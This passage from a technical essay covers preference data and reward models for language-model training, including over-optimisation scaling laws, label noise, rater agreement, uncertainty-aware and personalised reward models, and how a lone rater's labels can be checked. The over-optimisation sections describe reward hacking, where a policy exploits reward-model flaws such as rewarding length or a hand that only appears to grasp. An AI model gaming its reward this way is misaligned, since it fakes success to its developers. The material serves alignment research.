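Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 responses, and the gold score there is 1. Choosing the best of 1,400 instead would lower it to 0.94, although the proxy score would still be rising. If a better reward model reduced β to 0.2, the peak would be at the best of 1,400, with a gold score of 1.25.

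More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though Gao and colleagues found no formula relating α and β to the amount of data as simple as the one for model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely improved on chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially.

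The gap between the threshold and the 900 comparisons used for the backflip makes sense because the tasks were so different. The robot's reward model had to recognise one movement by one simple body, while Gao and colleagues needed a model that could judge responses to a broad range of written instructions.

It also may not apply to newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on the more recent Qwen3 models. They varied the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score they could reach with each amount. A single smooth curve fitted the whole range, which leaves little room for a sudden change at 2,000. The curve follows the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so it is very flat. (For the smallest proxy,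 the plain logarithm fitted almost as well.)

Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain from training:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread of true quality among responses, and *p* is the chance that any given response is relevant to a new prompt. If *p* is 0.1, the logarithm is 5.3 for 1,000 comparisons and 9.9 for 100,000. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 37%. But the formula also implies that the developer with 1,000 comparisons should stop sooner. Letting the policy drift past a divergence of about 5.3 can't raise the limit any further, and it risks over-optimisation.

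Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. The improvement with larger datasets could come from the extra comparisons, the extra prompts or both.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell in these methods too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between drift and quality but didn't remove the over-optimisation.

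### What a gold model leaves out

In these experiments the gold score is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real projects have a second gap, between the labels and what people want, which their set-up can't measure. They give the example of the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

Part of their analysis helps to show how the two gaps differ. Suppose the proxy's reward is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. When a developer selects responses for high reward, some of the apparent gain is real and some is lucky noise. The real share is

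Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)].

If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of quality, three-quarters of the predicted gain is real. Gathering more data reduces this noise, but it doesn't reduce a single rater's preference for short answers. A developer who used that rater's choices as the gold standard would see the score improve steadily as the dataset grew and would see no sign of the problem.

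Noise of this kind wastes effort but doesn't make the true score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the policy producing responses, as training proceeds, that are unlike any the reward model learned from. For instance, longer answers might be better among the training examples, and the reward model would then keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model for summaries had a weakness that a policy could exploit in this way. When human editors improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

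### Flipping labels on purpose

To find out how much labeling error a reward model can tolerate, Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training data. They describe performance as unaffected until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Reward model built on | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | SafeRLHF |
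|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat version, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

"Unaffected" is too generous, because a coin toss gets 50% of comparisons right, so a model can keep most of its accuracy and still lose much of what it learned. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 88.6% of that would leave it at 62%, a loss of 8 of its 20 points above chance. Keeping 78.9% would leave it at 55%, only 5 points above chance. The results for UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena are more impressive.

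A simple example shows why reward models survive random flips. If 90% of raters would choose response A and 30% of labels are then flipped at random, the share favouring A becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Most labels still favour A, so a model with enough data will still rank the two responses correctly, but the best-fitting gap between their rewards falls from 2.2 to about 0.7. Shen and colleagues likewise found that predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels. On UltraFeedback, the flips even cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original model had been overconfident.

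Flipping 30% of labels shrinks the average preference to 40% of its size, and for close comparisons a developer needs roughly six times as many labels to detect the smaller preference equally well. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons may be large enough to make up for this noise, but 2,000 comparisons are probably too few.

Aouad and colleagues used more realistic noise, in which errors were more likely when two responses were close in quality. The noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The best achievable score still followed roughly the same type of curve as the data grew, though the fit was slightly looser. A noisy dataset could follow the same type of curve and still give a lower score at every size.

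The noise in these experiments is random, whereas a rater's biases are systematic. Random flips affect long and short responses equally, so they can weaken a preference for long answers but not reverse it. Suppose 65% of the public would choose the longer response in a typical pair. Flipping 30% of labels at random leaves the longer response winning 56% of the time. But if a rater who likes brevity changes the same number of labels, always from the longer response to the shorter, the longer one wins only 35% of the time, and the reward model learns the opposite of what the public wants. The flip experiments are therefore reassuring about misclicks and tired raters, but they provide almost no evidence about how safe it is to rely on one person's taste.

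### Training on agreed or disputed comparisons

A developer might want to keep only the comparisons on which raters agree, to limit any harm from errors, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the Reddit comparisons from the OpenAI dataset that more than one person had judged. All 22 raters agreed on one comparison, while 22 raters split 11 to 11 on another, about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip.

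They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set with a spread of agreement levels similar to the full dataset's, and a random sample. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The reward model trained on the spread of agreement levels was the most accurate, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement comparisons was by far the least accurate.

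Disputed comparisons gave bad results because the label on an 11–11 split is random. The more useful finding is that near-unanimous comparisons weren't the best. Gooding and Mansoor think that one option in these is often obviously better, so the model learns little about subtle differences from them.

The training set also affected which qualities the reward model learned. The researchers compared each model's rewards with experts' scores for a separate collection of news summaries. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 would mean the two rankings match perfectly and 0 would mean they have no relationship.

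| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least agreed | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Most agreed | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on agreed comparisons was best at factual consistency, and the one trained on a spread was best at coherence and relevance. This may be because people readily agree that an invented fact is bad but differ over how a summary should be organised. The spread model had the highest overall accuracy but did much worse on factual consistency than the model trained on a random sample, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this weakness. There was only one small training set of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

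Stiennon and colleagues had tried filtering the same data in other ways, which generally made their reward model less accurate. Labels that raters had marked as low-confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. They were apparently right often enough to be worth keeping, as were labels from the raters who agreed least, whose removal brought no improvement.

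That seems to conflict with HelpSteer2-Preference, where leaving contested pairs in the data lowered the RewardBench score by a point. But the filters differed. Nvidia's team removed pairs on which several people disagreed, while OpenAI's removed comparisons about which one person was unsure, and an unsure person can still lean the same way as everyone else. The tests also differed. RewardBench contains only pairs with an accepted winner, which is the kind of pair a model is trained on when contested pairs are removed.

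A team with one label per comparison can't replicate either the Nvidia filter or the four training sets. It can record how confident each rater was, but the OpenAI result suggests caution about discarding comparisons based on that confidence.

### Fewer than 20 annotators and 26 million pairs

The more recent *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with 40 million preference pairs, over 99% of them with prompts or responses written by AI, from more than 40 public sources. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, some of them co-authors, worked on the data for about nine months. At the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, they would have produced around 100,000 in all.

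The annotators checked pairs under a detailed protocol, using search engines and AI assistants but making the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled a larger set, guided by similar examples that the annotators had judged. Finally, reward models trained on these labels helped sort the remaining tens of millions of pairs with no further human work, and about 26 million were kept.

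In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the initial dataset did not improve the reward model. Adding checked data steadily improved performance, and about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The researchers also tested what the human work contributed. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across their benchmarks and added data that people had checked in one of three ways.

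| What annotators had to work with | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The first row is closest to ordinary preference rating, but its gain is too small to be strong evidence of improvement. Each row used a different subset of the data, and the subsets had produced scores up to 0.6 points apart before the test. The gain from the full protocol is well above that difference. In a related test, filtering by language models without human guidance raised the score by only 0.1. Unaided people and unguided models therefore both helped little, and the biggest improvement came when a few people could look things up.

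This is encouraging for small teams, but it doesn't show that 20 people's preferences can represent everyone's. Most of the annotators' work was closer to checking answers than to expressing preferences, since the researchers estimate that about 75% of pairs had an objective answer, often about facts, mathematics or code. Annotators gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded those they couldn't decide. Much of the information also came from the original labels, which many other sources had supplied.

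### What a higher score means when a few people set the standard

Part of the Skywork evidence is circular because it uses the annotators' own labels as the standard. Liu and colleagues relabelled the pairs that their annotators had verified, to see which procedure came closest to the original human labels. On subjective pairs, people without AI tools matched those labels 76% of the time, while language models given the annotators' decisions on similar pairs matched them 84% of the time. The test can't show whether the models judged better than unaided people or reproduced the annotators' preferences from the examples.

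Outside benchmarks are more convincing, and some don't depend on anyone's taste. JudgeBench, for example, uses difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming where one response is correct. A higher score means the reward model is better at recognising right answers, however few people worked on its data.

The best test of whether the small team's tastes skewed the model is a set of 16,000 human preferences from the Chatbot Arena website, because the voters had no part in the project. Skywork's main 8-billion-parameter model agreed with 77.3% of these preferences, compared with 64.2% for the previous best open reward models. So the team's standards hadn't made the model diverge from the preferences of a broad group of website visitors, at least on average.

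Average accuracy can hide consistent errors for a minority of voters. Suppose 80% of voters prefer the longer answer in every pair and the other 20% prefer the shorter. A model that always picks the longer answer scores 80% but is wrong on every pair for the same fifth of the voters. A benchmark with one vote per pair and no record of who cast it would not show this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences, and that one reward model may not be able to represent conflicting ones. In early experiments, they noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn superficial features such as formatting, though they describe this observation as under-studied.

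They also give a reason to distrust any single benchmark score. Among the 31 open reward models they tested, models that scored above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer benchmarks than models that scored about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. A field can come to favor the answers that one benchmark rewards, much as a reward model learns to favor the answers that one rater prefers.

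### More raters or more items in a test

Benchmarks also need human labels, but the best balance between raters and items can differ from that for reward model training. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) studies how many ratings it takes to show that one model is better than another. The paper does not cover reward model training, and it uses ratings of safety, toxicity and offensiveness, where raters label one text at a time.

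Researchers repeatedly resampled real ratings to simulate a comparison between two models. One model behaved like the human raters, and the other did the same except that 30% of its answers were randomly altered. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to reliably tell the two apart. Some simulations treated each item's ratings as unrelated to those of other items. Others accounted for the same people having rated many items, so that a strict rater stayed strict across all of them.

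| Data and measure | Ignoring who rated what | Keeping track of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of conversations, match with the full spread of ratings | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxicity of comments, match with the most common rating | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |
| Toxicity of comments, match with the full spread of ratings | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

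Accounting for which rater gave each rating made differences between models look less certain, and a test on the toxicity data often needed two to five times as many ratings. Ignoring raters makes a test look more conclusive than it is, for the same reason that treating 36 linked comparisons as independent does.

On the toxicity data, one rating per item was the most efficient choice for comparing models against the most common rating, but testing whether a model reproduced the spread of opinion took many raters per item, since one rating has no spread. Pandita and colleagues also summarise two other 2026 studies by the same four researchers, which found that adding raters per item often made evaluations more reliable than adding items did. In one of them, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to capture the spread of responses, as long as more than ten people rated each item.

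The exact numbers are best read as rough estimates. Few datasets identify their raters and have many ratings per item, so the simulations often drew the same people repeatedly. When the researchers reduced the safety data to five raters, the results became more like the toxicity results, which suggests that having few raters per comment had influenced the latter.

These findings don't contradict the case for single labels in training, where similar comparisons help correct a mistaken label. A developer could reasonably collect one label per comparison for training and ten or more for a much smaller test set, and could then at least see where the reward model is confident but raters disagree.

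## Methods that use several labels, and methods for a lone rater

A developer with several labels for each comparison can use them in training as well as in tests. One way is to train on soft labels, but these make a pair that divides raters look much like a pair of equally good responses. Some newer reward models give each response one number for how much raters like it on average and another for how much their opinions vary.

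### Predicting a spread as well as an average

After finding that ordinary reward models can't recognise contested pairs, Zhang and colleagues built one that treats the reward for a response as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each rater's reward for response A is a draw from A's curve, and the same goes for B. The rater's label depends on the difference between the two draws, which has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

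σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

The last term is there because a rater who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other, which makes the difference vary less. During training, Zhang and colleagues set the correlation ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1.

Fixed thresholds then turn the difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of raters who would give that label. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the predicted shares are close to the actual shares.

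Suppose the two answers to the barking-dog prompt have means of 1.2 and 0.4, and ρ is zero. The table shows the predictions when the standard deviation of the difference is 1 and when it is 3.

| Label | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 24% | 41% |
| A slightly better | 38% | 13% |
| Tie | 29% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 9% | 11% |
| B significantly better | 1% | 22% |

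A leads by the same average amount in both columns, but in the second more than a fifth of raters strongly prefer B. To find such pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculate |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on 500 comparisons. A low value means the spreads are large compared with the gap, so the pair is probably contested.

They tested this on the human labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In the table, accuracy is the share of individual raters' choices that the model predicted correctly. Detection is the chance that the model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, so guessing would score 0.5.

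| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.683 | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every rater's label | 0.648 | 0.678 | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-variance model | 0.533 | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-variance model | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.615 | 0.582 |
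| Classifier that predicts the spread of 1–5 scores | – | 0.659 | – | 0.648 |

The new model predicts choices as well as the standard one and is better at finding contested pairs. The earlier version, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, treated the two rewards as independent and ignored ties and preference strength, which may explain its poor accuracy.

A detection score of 0.615 is still modest. A developer who used the classifier to remove contested pairs would also discard many undisputed ones, so it is more useful for deciding what a person should look at first. Zhang and colleagues ran it on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. For 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and another eight were ambiguous.

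Training this kind of model requires several labels per comparison, but the trained model can make predictions about comparisons that nobody has rated. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies the same idea to AI judges, training them to predict the distribution of human preferences instead of a single winner.

### Why votes alone can't determine the spread

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out a weakness in models that learn a mean and a spread only from which response won. With *r* for the mean and *s* for the standard deviation, and with independent rewards, the predicted vote is

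P(A beats B) = Φ[(r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)],

where Φ gives the area under a standard bell curve up to a point. A gap of 0.8 with a combined spread of 1 predicts that 79% of raters will choose A. So does a gap of 2.4 with a combined spread of 3. Asking more raters would measure the 79% more precisely without showing which explanation is right. Multiplying every mean and every spread in the dataset by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged.

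Labels for the strength of a preference help distinguish the two explanations. Under Zhang and colleagues' thresholds, the first predicts 29% ties and the second only 10%. The anchor paper reduces each label to a vote, so it needs other information to set the scale.

It gets this from two coarse judgements of each response on its own, called anchors: whether the response clears a low bar, and whether it clears a high one. Together they amount to grading it as bad, acceptable or good. Let the bars be τ₁ and τ₂, let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities of clearing them, and let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to those probabilities. Then

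s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, if the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of judgements place a response above the low bar and 16% above the high one, its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is about 3.9, because far more judgements fall outside the bars.

In simulations with known means and spreads, the method recovered both. But for real responses, the anchors came from AI models. One set used scores from a Skywork reward model, built in the project where fewer than 20 annotators guided the labelling of millions of pairs. Two others used DeepSeek models as judges. The bars were set at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

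With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref's votes, Bradley–Terry reached 72.6% accuracy on RewardBench, a mean-variance model without anchors reached 78.3%, and one with anchors reached 80.7% to 83.1%. The improvement was slight on PPE, a benchmark of human preferences, where the corresponding figures were 60.4%, 60.9%, and 60.5% to 61.3%.

Part of the RewardBench gain may come from copying a better judge, since the Skywork model that supplied one set of anchors scores 93.1%. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because the model anchored by DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83.1%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself scored 81.7%. The tests on real data measured accuracy and calibration, but not whether people disagreed more about responses with a larger predicted spread. An AI judge's ratings of "good" and "bad" may be a poor guide to that disagreement. A developer who wanted the spread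 to describe people could ask the raters to grade each response as bad, acceptable or good.

### Rewards that depend on the rater

A spread shows that people differ but not who wants what. A reward model can also learn each rater's preferences if every label carries a rater ID. One design gives each rater a separate output layer on top of a shared model. *Beyond Consensus* favours embeddings when there are thousands of raters with few labels each. An embedding is a short list of numbers that describes a rater, learned along with the rest of the model. Raters who like brevity end up with similar numbers, so what the model learns from one improves its predictions for the others.

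Knowing who gave each score also helps, because raters use a scale of 0 to 100 differently. *PEBS* (2026) estimates a correction for each rater. A correction based on a handful of ratings would be mostly noise, so the method shrinks it towards the average rater's. In a simple version, if someone's scores run 15 points above everyone else's, the developer might subtract only 5 points after five ratings but 13.5 after 90.

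Personal reward models predict a different reward for each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one that infers what a user wants, such as formal or casual responses, from a small set of that user's earlier choices.

The reference set can be very small. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 59.8% accuracy on Chatbot Arena data with one earlier choice per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. On PRISM, its accuracy was about 65% to 68%, depending on how many typical user profiles the model could use. In *One Adapts to Any* (2026), the experiments on Reddit summaries used 100 or 150 comparisons from each person in the training data and 50 from each new person. Both papers used real people's choices.

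A few choices are enough because the model has already learned from many other people and only has to place the new user among them. A lone rater's dataset contains no choices from other people to learn from. But direct questions can work if the aim is only to find the best response for one person from a fixed set. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), people made 5 to 20 comparisons from a pool of 20 texts or 40 images, without being told which method was choosing the pairs. The improvements seen with simulated users also appeared with real ones.

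### Objections to personal rewards

Personal rewards require the developer to keep a record of each person's choices, which can reveal their religion or politics. The record can identify people by something other than their name, and three choices about length or tone reveal very little. The risk is greater if the prompts are stored with the choices, because a message that mentions an illness and a small town can identify its writer even without a name.

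A more serious worry is that a reward model fitted to one user may learn to agree with that user about everything, because people like answers that agree with them. One remedy is to personalise length, format and tone while keeping a shared reward for accuracy and safety. This would work for the barking dog question, where the dispute is over whether the answer should be three sentences or a page. It would work less well for MultiPref's question about physically disciplining a pet, because raters disagree about whether to give the advice at all.

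Personal rewards also don't settle what to do when many people receive the same output, or when one person's request could affect someone else, so somebody has to choose a rule. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who have the model refuse if any user thinks it should, or ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The first rule gives the most cautious user a veto. Both rules can also lower a model's scores in tests with AI judges. One such judge gave answers that asked for clarification an average of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for answers that covered several interpretations. In the 21 WildBench cases where some models had refused, the judge always preferred the model that complied.

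In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) suggest adapting models to communities as a middle course. Each decision would then bind fewer people, but someone would still have to decide where one community ends and how to treat its minorities.

### When more human labels cost too much

Padmakumar and colleagues proposed a cheap substitute for extra raters. They asked a language model, Llama 3 70B, to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness so that its answers could vary. If *k* of the ten judgements favour one response, the margin is

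m = |k − 5| / 5,

which is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for eight to two, and 0 for an even split. They subtracted this margin from the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry loss, so training pushes the rewards further apart when the ten judgements agree.

They tested the result on 150 pairs. Three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the reward model's prediction. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs with more than one acceptable answer and stayed at 0.80 on the 44 pairs with a single right answer. It rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on PRISM but fell on two of the other datasets, with only 25 pairs from each. The estimates are guesses about disagreement, which are closer to real disagreement than a simulation is but aren't the same as ten people's votes.

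The formula has a particular weakness with single-rater data because it measures how much the synthetic votes agree with each other, but not whether they agree with the rater. If the rater chose B and all ten AI judgements favoured A, the margin would be 1, and training would push B's reward further above A's. A lone rater's most unusual choices could therefore get the largest margins.

Another approach uses AI to label most of the data and a few trusted labels to correct the resulting estimate. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer response in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. People also judge 200 comparisons. On those 200, the AI prefers the longer response 68% of the time and people prefer it 58%. The AI overstates the preference by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 60%.

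With few trusted labels, the correction is itself noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept some of the AI's bias in return for less noise, and apply the idea to each adjustment during training. When AI labels are unlimited, the best weight on the human correction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where *B* is the size of the AI's bias, *S* is the variation in the trusted signal that the AI labels can't account for, and *n* is the number of trusted labels used in that adjustment. If *B*² is 0.01 and *S* is 1, the weight is 0.5 with 100 labels and 0.9 with 900.

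In Frankel and colleagues' hardest reward-model test, 1% of the training comparisons (roughly 780) kept their original labels, and the simulated AI labels were wrong 20% of the time. The method predicted 77% of held-out preferences, compared with 70% for the best alternative and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. Most of the AI errors in these experiments were random flips. The researchers also used labels from real reward models, with 5% trusted labels, and accuracy rose from 66% to between 73% and 78%.

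In one of those results, an untrained model that agreed with the trusted labels only half the time, no better than chance, still raised accuracy to 71%. This is puzzling because such labels contain no information about preferences, so some of the benefit probably comes from another effect of the training procedure. The experiments also treated each trusted label as correct and didn't test disagreement between people. If all the trusted labels came from one rater, the method would correct the AI towards that rater's taste.

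Developers can also try to get more from labels that users supply for free. Cai and Li estimate how attentive each user is from how often that user prefers a stronger model's response to a weaker model's. If μ is the rate at which a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user who clicks at random should choose it in about 25. Chance moves each count by three or four, so 50 comparisons are usually enough to tell the two users apart. When both responses come from the same model, μ is 0.5 and the counts can't distinguish the two users.

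Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each, then trained a language model on labels from the 80% who seemed most attentive. In one setting, filtering raised the model's win rate against the starting model from 63% to 67%. In another, it raised the rate from 67% to 68%, and there was no gain when μ was 0.5. The attentive users' choices came from a reward model and the careless users' choices from a coin toss, so the experiment included no careful users with different tastes.

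A developer can also reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which pairs to show. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts a method from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores. After each round, the method pairs the items whose next result is hardest to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average to rank 100 items. Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better, so the method saved about 86%. The items and raters were simulated, and any item could be compared with any other, whereas raters of chatbots normally compare responses to the same prompt.

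An unpredictable result isn't always informative. Suppose a reward model gives A a 50% chance of winning. If every plausible version of the model also gives A 50%, the developer will learn nothing from the rater's choice. If half of the plausible versions give A 90% and the other half give it 10%, the choice provides about half a bit of information about which half is right. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, choose pairs by how much of this information they expect to gain, using a fast way to keep track of many plausible reward models. Their method matched or beat other ways of estimating uncertainty on benchmarks of simulated control tasks, which didn't include language responses or disagreement between people.

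Pair selection suits a lone rater, who can give only a limited number of judgements. But the selected pairs are harder than average, so agreement measured on them will usually be too low, and any check on the rater needs a random sample of pairs.

### A design for one person and 1,000 judgements

Suppose one person can make 1,000 judgements and a second person can make 150. The first person judges 900 different comparisons and, without being told, judges 100 of them again with the left and right responses swapped. The second person judges 150 of the 900, chosen at random, without seeing the first person's answers. The 100 repeats should ideally come from those 150, so that both checks cover the same sort of comparison.

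*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeats from any one user. A lone rater who has agreed to do 1,000 comparisons can easily supply them. If accuracy rises by about a point with each doubling of the data, as it did for Reddit summaries, using 100 of the 1,000 for repeats would lower it by less than 0.2 points.

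| Check | Comparisons | Example result | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person chooses the same response again | 100 | 83% | 7 points |
| The two people choose the same response | 150 | 73% | 7 points |
| First person chooses the left-hand response | 900 | 50% | 3 points |

The margin of error for the two people's agreement rate is 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 150), or about 7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 66% and 80%. That is precise enough to distinguish ordinary agreement from near-random choices, but not to tell whether these two people agree more than InstructGPT's contractors did.

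In this example, the two people disagree 27% of the time, and the first person disagrees with their own earlier answer 17% of the time. The 10-point gap would suggest lasting differences between them, but its margin of error is also about 10 points, so the evidence is borderline. A 20-point gap would be clear evidence. Saravanan and colleagues derived this comparison for raters drawn at random from one pool. With two particular people, the gap could also mean that the second is more careless, so that person should repeat some comparisons too.

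Swapping the sides of the two responses when a comparison is repeated shows whether position affects the rater's choice. Without the swap, a rater who always clicked on the left would look perfectly consistent. A rater who changes their answer on a swapped repeat has chosen the same side twice. If 17 answers change because of random slips, about half should be left both times and half right both times. Thirteen or more on one side would suggest a habit of choosing that side.

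The repeats should also come at different times of day and at least several days apart. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels systematically. A tired rater who starts choosing whichever response is quicker to read may be consistent within an evening but not between morning and evening, and repeats ten minutes apart would miss this.

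The roughly 40 comparisons on which the two people disagree can reveal a difference in taste. If the first person chose the shorter response in 27 or more of them, chance would be unlikely to explain the pattern. A developer could look for differences in format or tone in the same way, but if they test many features, one will probably look significant by accident.

The 150 comparisons are most useful as a test set. The developer trains the reward model on the first person's labels for the other 750, then measures how well it predicts each person's choices on the 150. If it predicts 75% of the first person's choices and 60% of the second's, it has probably learned habits that the second person doesn't share.

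None of this corrects those habits. The design may show that the first person likes shorter answers than the second does, but not which of them is closer to the people who will use the model. The developer could use the second person's labels to weaken the preference for brevity, but the result would be a mix of two people's tastes. With at most two people per comparison, there is far too little data to train a mean-variance model. And when both people prefer a confident but false answer, the design records only that they agree. Splitting the 150 comparisons among ten people, 15 each, would give a better idea of how typical the first person is, though 15 answers are too few to learn much about any of the ten.
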